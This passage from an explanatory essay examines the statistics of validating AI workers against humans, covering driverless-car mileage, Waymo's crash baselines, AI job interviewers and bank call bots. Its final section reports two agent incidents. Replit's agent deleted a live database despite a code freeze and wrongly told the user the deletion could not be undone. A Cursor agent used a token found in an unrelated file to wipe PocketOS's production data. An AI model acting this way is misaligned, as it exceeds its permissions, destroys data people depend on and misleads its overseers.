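Most employers don't know how often their own staff make serious errors, so a comparison with people means measuring both sides. Suppose people make a serious error in one task out of 1,000, the AI is exactly as good, and the employer wants to rule out that the AI's rate is double the human one. As in the screening trial, the uncertainty in the ratio of the two rates depends almost entirely on the number of errors. With x errors on each side, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(2/x). For a 5% risk of passing an AI at the limit, and 80% power,

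(1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/x) = ln 2 = 0.693

This gives x = 26. If people make one serious error per 1,000 tasks, each side has to complete about 26,000 tasks, or 52,000 in total. At one error per 10,000 tasks, each side has to complete 260,000.

An employer who already knew the human rate exactly would need only about 9,700 tasks, all done by the AI. Driving is close to this case because police have recorded people's crashes for decades, over billions of miles. Nearly all the uncertainty from small numbers is therefore in the AI's crash rate.

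### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

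They also considered two harder questions, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
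| Miles to show an improvement on people, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

The 275-million-mile figure is the best known of these, and people sometimes treat it as a target. But a fleet that was 20% safer than human drivers would cover that distance without a death only about 9% of the time. A regulator who required this would keep most such fleets off the road, and people would go on dying in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Kalra and Paddock also warn about this kind of error. They conclude that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before they release the cars, and they recommend pilot schemes, other kinds of testing, and rules that regulators revise as evidence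 comes in.

### What Littlewood and Strigini showed about software

Engineers had faced the same problem with aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

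Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and we have no other information about it. If it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, its chance of surviving t₀ hours was e^(−λt₀). Starting with every value of λ equally likely, we now give each value a weight proportional to that chance. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over those weights gives

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of lasting another 1,000. To have even odds of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

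An engineer who is already confident in the program can reach a strong conclusion sooner, but that conclusion rests mostly on the initial confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but there is only time to test it for 1,000 hours. The engineer essentially has to believe that the program meets this requirement before the test begins.

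That belief could come from the developer's record, but such records are usually short. If a team has built ten programs and all ten met the standard, the same sort of calculation gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting it. The remaining 8% chance of failing the standard is far too high for an aircraft.

Finding and fixing faults helps less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so a long run without failures before the repair is weaker evidence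 about the repaired program.

This applies to extreme requirements, which most office work doesn't have. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when they had meant that the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. A large company can afford to rule out a serious error rate of one in 1,000, but not one in a million by testing alone.

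### How Waymo's human baseline works

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo, which now gives more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By Waymo's count, they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo drove most of these miles while carrying passengers, so the public was exposed to the risk while Waymo gathered the evidence.

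Based on the rates and percentages Waymo publishes, its cars were in about 183 injury crashes, and human drivers would have been in about 1,024 over the same distance. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% range for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Chance therefore adds little uncertainty, and the result depends mostly on whether the 1,024 estimate is accurate.

To calculate it, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive. They include only passenger vehicles on non-freeway streets in the counties where Waymo operates. They then make three adjustments.

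The US road safety agency estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so the researchers raise the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for this. The estimate is national and may not fit each city, but without the correction Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

They also count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes. If two human drivers collide, both have had a crash, and the human total includes both drivers' miles. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

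Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas and taxis spend a lot of time there.

The baseline isn't adjusted for time of day because the mileage data are yearly averages, though people crash more often late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is right for measuring the effect of adding Waymo's cars to today's traffic. But a taxi company that wants to replace sober professional drivers would need a baseline for them, and Waymo says no public data exist to build one. The age of the human-driven cars is a smaller problem. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

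Independent researchers also find a large reduction in crashes, but they disagree with Waymo about where it is largest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the results by city, and the table compares them with Waymo's own.

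| City | Reduction in injury crashes, by Waymo's count | Reduction in crashes, by the Institute's count |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

San Francisco has the largest crash reduction in Waymo's analysis and the smallest in the Institute's. The two studies probably count different kinds of crash, since the Institute's overall rate for Waymo is nearly twice Waymo's own rate for injury crashes. But the estimates for human drivers may matter as much. In Waymo's data, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the estimates for human drivers are 6.71 and 2.49. How much safer Waymo seems therefore varies between cities mainly because the human estimates vary. Both studies find Waymo safer in all three cities, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size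 in any one city.

### Which outcomes are still too rare

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers. Although three is a small count, the expected count is large enough that the 95% range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The count of three excludes any crash for which Waymo couldn't get the police report in time, but even if the true number were eight, the reduction would be 86%.

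Waymo says it has too few miles to judge either fatal crashes or freeway driving separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if no one had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, that would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was below the human one. With one death, the true rate could still be about 1.6 times the human rate. These figures are rough because the national rate includes motorcycles, freeways and country roads.

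Individual versions of the software are hard to judge too. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars and their software change constantly, so the record may come from a different system than the one now on the road. Waymo pools all its versions because smaller groups give less certain results. Human drivers would have about four serious-injury crashes in 20 million miles. If a new version drove that far without one, that would rule out only rates above about 70% of the human rate.

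Lorenzo Strigini agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that their calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (quoted by Jones, 2025, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on an engineering mailing list). An AI worker that gets a new model every few months breaks that assumption more often than a car does.

### Construction closures on the freeway

Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after its cars entered construction zones, it accepted restrictions, made corrections and paused freeway rides nationwide. It began gradually bringing them back in late July. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, one of its cars tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

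California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban will last until the company can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities.

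The ban and the 82% are compatible. Waymo says these incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes, and the 82% also excludes freeways. But even an average that included construction closures could hide a serious problem with them. Suppose closures made up 0.1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars had injury crashes there at 20 times the average human rate. Its overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 per million miles, still 80% below the human rate.

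The reduction also varied by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. An employer who relies on an average should ask for the results by type of task and expect some types to have too few cases to judge.

### When every copy has the same fault

Three human drivers might follow each other into a closed lane, but they would be unlikely to all tend to miss closures in general. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others probably will too. Manufacturers likewise recall vehicles for a defect they have in common.

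Shared faults change both how much damage errors do and how long they take to find. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clerks, each of whom makes a serious error on one day in 1,000. The firm sees about one error a day and learns to catch them. If it replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of an AI that all fail together on one day in 1,000, perhaps because a bank has changed the format of its statements, the average error rate is the same. But the firm sees nothing wrong for about three years and then gets 1,000 errors in one day.

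A week-long test of those copies could cover hundreds of thousands of tasks and still have a 99% chance of missing the fault. Tasks done on the same day share the same conditions, so for this fault the test amounts to seven observations. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one bad day in 1,000 takes about 3,000 days without one, or eight years, no matter how many tasks are run each day.

Reimer thinks driverless cars will have to be far safer than human drivers as they spread. One argument for this standard is that many cars could fail at once, and a city can cope with scattered crashes more easily than with the same number in an hour.

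Having a second, different AI check the first helps less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1% of tasks are hard, and that two AI systems each fail on a random half of the hard tasks and on no others. Each fails on 0.5% of all tasks, so if their failures were independent across all tasks, both would fail on 0.0025% of them, or one in 40,000. But both fail on a quarter of the hard tasks, which is 0.25% of all tasks, or one in 400.

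### Can stress tests and simulation do it faster?

Developers can build a construction closure on a test track, or simulate a million of them overnight, instead of waiting for a car to encounter one. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests for this reason, and such tests are clearly the quickest way to find faults that would rarely show up on the road.

Getting an error rate per mile from them also requires knowing how often cars meet closures, which can only be learned by observing real roads. Suppose a car wrongly enters 2% of simulated closures. If cars on the freeway meet a closure every 1,000 miles, each will wrongly enter one about every 50,000 miles. If they meet one every 10,000 miles, it will happen about every 500,000 miles.

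When the tester does know how often a condition occurs, the test can require far fewer tasks. Suppose an AI bookkeeper makes serious errors only when a client's documents contradict each other, which happens in one task out of 100. To show that the overall rate of serious errors is below one in 10,000, the tester needs to show that the AI makes them in less than 1% of the contradictory cases. That takes 300 contradictory cases without a serious error, instead of 30,000 error-free tasks of all kinds.

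The word "only" is the weak point, because the other 99% of tasks may contain a kind of error nobody has thought of. Ruling that out to the same standard takes about 30,000 ordinary tasks. Engineers can avoid this problem with a bridge, because a bridge that holds twice its maximum load will also hold a normal one. Software has no single kind of load to increase. It fails on particular combinations of events, so a program can survive an extreme case and fail on an ordinary one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see stress testing as a way to find faults in software rather than to measure its reliability.

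Simulation also needs a way to check whether each result is right. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but they pointed out that the question then becomes whether the simulator and whatever checks the answers can be trusted. The check can be as simple as whether a car hit anything, but checking a tax return or a contract takes an expert. Using an automated judge instead brings back the problem of missed flaws.

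Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the crashes were real, there is no need to guess how often such situations occur, and the results are good evidence that the software would prevent many deaths that people cause. But the collection contains only crashes that people had, so it can't include one that the software would cause and a person would not. Similarly, a set of cancers that radiologists found can't include the ones they missed.

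Waymo approves each new software version by testing it in several ways against criteria set in advance, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works. Approving software this way is sensible, since a new version has no crash record, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own tests until the version has driven enough miles to be judged on its record.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggested designing systems so that nobody has to prove such low error rates. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry told designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and to add separate protection instead. Similarly, an employer whose AI pays invoices can have the bank refuse any payment above a fixed amount. The limit caps the cost of each error, including kinds that no test has found, but doesn't make errors rarer.

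## AI job interviewers and bank call handlers in place of staff

An employer can also test an AI worker by giving it the job for a while. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a blind version of this, the economic Turing test, on a podcast in July 2025 (transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). A manager contracts an agent to do a particular job for one or three months, then decides whether to hire it. If the manager decides to hire the agent and it "turns out to be a machine rather than a person", it has passed for that role.

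Mann says he didn't invent the test. He uses it to define "transformative AI", which would pass it for "50% of money-weighted jobs". He has in mind a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Weighting by money means one job paying $4,000 a month counts as much as ten paying $400. Mann adds that the exact threshold doesn't matter much.

### What one manager's yes can show

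Over a month on the job, a manager can see what a finished file can't show: how the worker takes corrections, what it does when a client changes their mind, and whether last week's work causes trouble this week. Epoch AI's tests on its own jobs also used realistic assignments, but each model tried each one only once.

Keeping the manager blind for a month would be difficult, because the manager will soon recognize an agent that answers every message within seconds, even at 3 a.m. The tester could slow it down, but then the manager would be judging a slower worker than the one the firm would get.

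Even a properly blind yes is limited evidence. Suppose that after a month, managers keep 90% of workers who are up to the job and 40% of those who aren't, because a month is short and firing people is unpleasant. A yes is then 90/40 = 2.25 times as likely for a good worker as for a bad one. If the manager thought the agent had an even chance of being good enough, a yes raises that to

2.25/(2.25 + 1) = 69%

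Three managers who independently say yes would raise it to 92%.

These mistakes matter more when the results go into a basket. Suppose an AI is really up to 30% of the jobs, all equally paid. With managers like these, it would pass in

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%

of them, so it would clear Mann's 50% threshold while being unfit for most of the jobs. To correct for this, the tester needs to know how often managers keep people who turn out to be bad at the work, which means running the same trials with people.

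A month is also too short to reveal most rare errors. A positive result covers only one role in one firm, probably at a time of year when the workload was typical.

### 67,056 applications for call-center jobs

No one seems to have run the economic Turing test as Mann describes it, but the economists Jabarian and Henkel (2025) have measured what happens when AI takes over one part of a job. For *Voice AI in Firms*, they worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month.

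Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. Of the eligible applicants, 40,103 were randomly assigned to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and the other 13,396 could choose. The AI interviewed applicants by phone, following the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. Whether the interviewer was AI or human, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

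Neither applicants nor recruiters were blind to whether an AI had conducted the interview. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Recruiters knew because they reviewed either an interview they had conducted or a recording of the AI's.

The firm's recruiters didn't expect much from the AI. In a survey after the experiment, 48% predicted that applicants it had interviewed would be less likely to stay in the job, and only 13% predicted that they would be more likely to. The results went the other way:

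| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 3,904 (9.73%) | 1,179 (8.70%) |
| Started the job | 2,653 (6.62%) | 763 (5.63%) |
| Still there after a month | 2,172 (5.42%) | 626 (4.62%) |
| Stayed a month, out of those who started | 82% | 82% |

Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by staff, 18% more likely to start and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. The 95% range for the last figure is about 7% to 28%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

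The last row of the table, calculated from the counts above it, shows that people who had spoken to the AI were no more likely to stay once they had started work. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, a university summary, gives a 6% improvement in retention among people who accepted an offer and started, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. The firm gained more employees who stayed because recruiters made more offers and more of the people who accepted them started.

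### Better interviews or more generous recruiters?

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI drew out more useful information. Its interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 in the recruiters' interviews, and applicants' answers had more of the features that were associated with job offers in the human interviews. But recruiters may also have been more lenient toward interviews they hadn't conducted. They gave the AI's interviews higher scores on average, entirely because they gave fewer of the lowest scores. They gave the top score about equally often to both.

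Retention helps to decide between these explanations. The share of starters who stayed a month was the same in both groups, to within about three percentage points either way. The reasons for leaving were also the same, and the employer initiated about 41% of departures in each group. If recruiters had lowered their standards, we would expect the extra hires to be worse and more of them to leave. The results are therefore good evidence against a large drop in standards, but a month is early to judge. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast discussion of the paper, note that only about 2% of all applicants in the human group still had the job after 120 days.

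People can also stay in a job they do badly. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the paper, reports no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. The strength of that evidence depends on how large a decline the data can rule out. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, calls the productivity result "narrower" than the results for offers and retention.

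The firm could settle the question of leniency with a blind comparison. It could remove the AI's introduction from the AI interview transcripts, mix them with transcripts of human interviews, and give them all to recruiters who had conducted none of the interviews. If those recruiters still favored the applicants the AI had interviewed, the reason couldn't be leniency toward a colleague's or a machine's interview.

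A second complication is that the AI could call an applicant straight away, while a human interview had to wait for a free recruiter. Benzell and Fradkin point out that the experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the AI's questions and its availability, and that the gains were especially large for people who applied online. The combined effect is what matters to a firm deciding whether to use the system, since it would get both, but it doesn't by itself show that AI is a better interviewer.

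Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study, though he and Henkel had registered their plan in advance and the firm had no role in the analysis. Jabarian thinks today's voice AI is best suited to high-volume, structured roles. Fradkin's confidence that AI interviews work rose from 20% to 75% for call-center jobs, but only from 1% to 5% for jobs in general.

### What the transcripts would have missed

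If experts had judged the interviews only by their transcripts, they would probably have favored the AI, since it covered more topics. But human recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement, for example by living too far away. Ending those interviews early was a sensible use of time, even though it made the transcripts look worse. The number of topics also stopped predicting offers once Jabarian and Henkel accounted for test scores and other differences between applicants.

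Transcripts also make it easy to leave out failures. In the AI group, about 5% of interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% ended because the system broke down. Those applicants remain in the 40,103, so the higher rate of offers already accounts for them. *Can AI interview?* (2026) is a much smaller comparison of AI-led and human-led chat interviews. On the first day, the AI repeated questions and wandered off the subject, so the researchers discarded all four of its interviews and fixed the system. The final analysis covers 41 interviews, with around 20 in each group, so the discarded ones were roughly a sixth of those the AI had conducted. Excluding them is fair if the question is how well the repaired system interviews, but an employer who adopts such a system also has to deal with its early faults.

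Some applicants never produce a transcript. Fortune (2026) reports that about four in ten job candidates have dropped out of hiring rounds that required an AI interview, far more than the 5% in the Philippines. But the Fortune figure covers all the interviews a person has ever faced and comes from a different labor market.

When Jabarian and Henkel let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, because the AI was available at any hour. The AI also phoned applicants who hadn't replied, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted, which may have swayed some of them. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language compared with 3.37 for those who chose a person. If a firm offers the choice and the AI group later performs worse, the AI interviews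 may therefore not be the cause.

Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally overall in a survey that 14% of those invited completed. They found the AI less natural, but a smaller share reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%) than after a human one (6.0%).

Surprisingly, hiring took longer with AI interviews. For people who applied remotely and went on to start work, the median wait for an interview fell from 0.51 to 0.32 days, but the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19. That overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the evidence for the longer wait for an offer is stronger. A recruiter who has just interviewed someone can decide on the spot, but an AI interview waits in a queue until a recruiter listens to it. Fradkin suspects that the delay comes from procedure rather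 than reluctance. If so, the firm can fix it, particularly since recruiters who no longer conduct interviews have more time to review them.

The delay in reviewing interviews also affects cost, but Jabarian and Henkel's estimates don't include that effect. They estimate that, at Philippine wages, a human-led interview costs $2.48 and an AI-led one costs between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier. AI therefore saves at most $1.18 per interview there, and at the highest price it costs more than a person.

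Other 2026 research examines the decision that this experiment left to people. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a recruitment field experiment in which algorithms assess answers that applicants record online without an interviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an employer when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. So applicants' tolerance of AI interviewers may depend partly on knowing that a person will decide.

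### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia did not run anything like a controlled experiment. According to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*, the bank's voice bot went live in June 2025, asking callers what they needed and passing them to a specialist where appropriate. In July, the bank announced that 45 customer service jobs were redundant. By then it had observed the bot in real use for a month or two, about as long as Mann's trial.

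In August, the bank reversed the decision and apologized. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The workers could keep their jobs, move to another role there, or leave with a payment.

The bank's statement doesn't mention call volumes. The claims about them come from the Finance Sector Union, which had taken the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. According to the union's account in Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*, the bank had said that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but union members said calls were rising, with staff working overtime and team leaders answering phones. The union's own *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* adds that management admitted it had not properly considered that the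 increase would last for several months. The union and the bank had opposing interests in how well the bot appeared to perform, and neither published the weekly counts that would show who was right.

They could both have been right. If the bank was getting 50,000 calls a week before the bot and would have had 54,000 without it, the bot could have saved staff 2,000 calls a week and still left them with 52,000, more than before. Comparing June with July can't separate the bot's effect from that of a busy winter, but sending a random half of callers to the bot could have done so.

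A reduction of 2,000 calls a week also looks small for 45 jobs. It comes to about nine calls per person per working day, or an hour and a half of work at ten minutes a call. The bot may have saved time in other ways, for instance by sending callers to the right specialist, but fewer calls alone would hardly have made 45 full-time jobs unnecessary.

A small error in estimating call volume can make waits much longer, because waiting times rise steeply as a call center approaches capacity. Suppose 100 calls an hour arrive at random and last six minutes on average, which is exactly enough work for ten people. By the standard Erlang C formula for call centers, 12 staff would keep the average wait to about 80 seconds. Either losing one of them or receiving 10% more calls would raise it to about four minutes.

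### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went further and then changed course. It claimed that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer service conversations within a month of launch, according to Gizmodo, and later that it was doing the work of 700 agents. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a page from the investor Sequoia Capital, puts the saving at about $40 million a year.

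Fortune (2025) reported in May that Klarna was hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality".

Klarna's hiring of new remote workers does not prove that its chatbot failed, though people often cite it as proof. Both "lower quality" and the figure of 700 agents are executives' judgments, not measurements. Siemiatkowski also hoped that the new workers would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced human agents, so at least part of the plan was to replace one group of people with another. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that he denied the hiring was a reversal on AI.

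### What a comparison of single calls could have caught

Either company could have given judges recordings or transcripts of calls, some handled by the AI and some by staff, and asked which customers got better service. Judges might have recognized the bank's AI by its voice, but transcripts would have made this less likely. If the sample included difficult requests, the test should have revealed any curt or wrong answers from Klarna's chatbot before customers noticed them. It could also have shown whether the bank's bot sent people to the wrong department.

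It could not have shown the effect on the rest of the operation. Suppose that in every 100 calls, 60 are simple and take four minutes, while 40 are hard and take 12. The bot handles all the simple ones as well as any person would, so it passes every blind comparison. It now takes 60% of the calls, but only

(60 × 4)/(60 × 4 + 40 × 12) = 33%

of the work. A manager who cuts 60% of the staff leaves the rest with two-thirds more work than they can do. Every call they take is now a hard one, and their average call length rises from 7.2 to 12 minutes, so they may look as if they have become slower.

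If one in ten of the bot's callers calls back and needs a 12-minute conversation with a person, the share of work saved falls from 33% to 23%. A judge who hears only the first call may think it went well. Counting repeat calls from the same customer would reveal the problem without judges.

Customers who give up are harder to find. Mann says on the podcast that Intercom, which sells customer service software, resolves 82% of queries without a human. What that figure means depends on how Intercom counts people who abandon the conversation. If it counted every query that never reached a person as resolved, and customers gave up on 10% of all queries, the true rate would be 72%. Some of those customers will switch to a competitor, and a bank might see this only in its account closures months later.

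Evaluating the whole operation can also favor AI. Mann argues that when AI takes the easy requests, staff can investigate difficult ones they would previously have dropped. Commonwealth Bank similarly told the Cootamundra Herald that automating simple queries let its teams focus on complex ones. A comparison of single calls would miss this benefit too, because the dropped requests never became calls to compare.

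The bank could have measured most of these effects by assigning customers, rather than calls, to the bot or to staff and following them for a year. To detect a rise in account closures from 5% to 6% with 80% power, it would need about 8,200 customers in each group, which is not many for a large bank.

However, if both groups share one queue for a person, any hard or repeat calls that the bot creates make everyone wait longer. The comparison then shows little difference, even though service has become worse for both groups. The bank could avoid this by giving each group its own staff, or by switching the bot on and off in randomly chosen weeks. The recruitment experiment has a milder form of this problem, since the same recruiters handled both kinds of interview.

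### Employers hire people on less evidence

These requirements may seem unfair to AI. The Philippine recruiters decided whether to hire someone based on a 10-to-20-minute interview and a 30-minute test. Applicants did not have to complete 220 graded tasks or wait for a trial with 8,200 customers per group. Of those who received an offer after a human interview, only 53% started the job and were still there a month later. If an AI's work is as good as theirs in a blind comparison, there is already better evidence for using the AI than there was for hiring them.

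The main reply is that employers already know a lot about people. If 95% of people with a certain qualification and work record are up to the job, and the manager keeps 90% of good workers and 40% of bad ones after a month, then a decision to keep someone raises the chance that they are good enough from 95% to 98%. For an unfamiliar AI with an even chance of being good enough, the same decision raises it to 69%. The trial is equally informative in both cases, but most of the employer's confidence in the person comes from experience with earlier workers.

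From that experience, employers also know which abilities go together. The Philippine recruiters assessed applicants' experience, English, likelihood of quitting, and salary expectations. They had little need to check whether an applicant would invent a refund policy during a call, because someone who speaks well and reasons sensibly will rarely do that. Tests designed for people are least likely to check for mistakes that people rarely make, so an AI could get top marks on the same language test and still invent a policy.

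Employers also have protection when they misjudge a hire. A nurse or an electrician needs a license, which takes years of supervised work to get and can be revoked for serious misconduct. A professional can be personally liable for negligence. A new employee also works beside colleagues who make different mistakes and may notice the new employee's, while copies of one AI make the same mistakes.

These protections are weaker in some jobs, such as call handling, where workers have no license to lose and employers would seldom sue them. An employer can also arrange substitutes for these protections, such as a contract that makes the AI's supplier pay for losses.

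An AI can build up a track record much faster than a person can. One that takes 10,000 calls a day will take 200,000 in a month of 20 working days, and the employer can record them all. Few employers have a comparable record of a job applicant's work. The AI's record is most useful if the supplier doesn't change the model and somebody checks enough of the calls to know which ones went badly.

For routine calls, the comparison with hiring is a fairly good argument for letting an AI start, because mistakes usually do little harm, there are plenty to learn from, and the employer can reverse its decision. It is a much weaker argument for dismissing the staff a month later. Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks partly because the 45 people were still available. If a bank kept a random 5% of callers with human staff for a full year, it could compare the AI with people in both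 busy and quiet months, and it would still have staff who knew the job if it needed to reverse course.

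## Agents with access to live systems: harm the finished work does not show

Commonwealth Bank had time to correct its mistake, but an AI agent with access to live systems can do serious damage in seconds. Agents run commands and send requests to other software. Some of those actions don't show in the finished work, so a judge who sees only the work can't assess them.

### Replit's agent and the contacts database

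In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building a web app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events for software entrepreneurs. He had asked the agent to build the pages users see (the front end) for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

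Lemkin then declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database anyway. By SaaStr's own account, the database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this was wrong and that he got the data back.

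A judge of the code would probably have been impressed. In a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that just before the deletion "we rewrote core pages and made them much better". The contacts were in the database, so the code for those pages would not have shown the loss. A judge who opened the app while the database was empty would have noticed, but one who tried it with sample data or after the recovery would have seen a good app.

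### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a more damaging case from April 2026. Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had led the Remote Labor Index in February.

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When a login detail didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, which works like a password, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, the one customers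 relied on.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway, the hosting company, has since recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

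The two companies disagree about who was at fault. Crane says Railway gave every token full power over an account. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to choose. But they agree about what the agent did, and since each had reasons to challenge the other's story, that part is fairly reliable.

Deleting a volume takes a request to the hosting company and changes nothing in PocketOS's code. A judge who compared the agent's code with a careful developer's would have found no sign of the deletion. In most blind comparisons the deletion couldn't have happened, because the AI gets a folder of files but not a company's passwords.

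### What no number of deliverables will reveal

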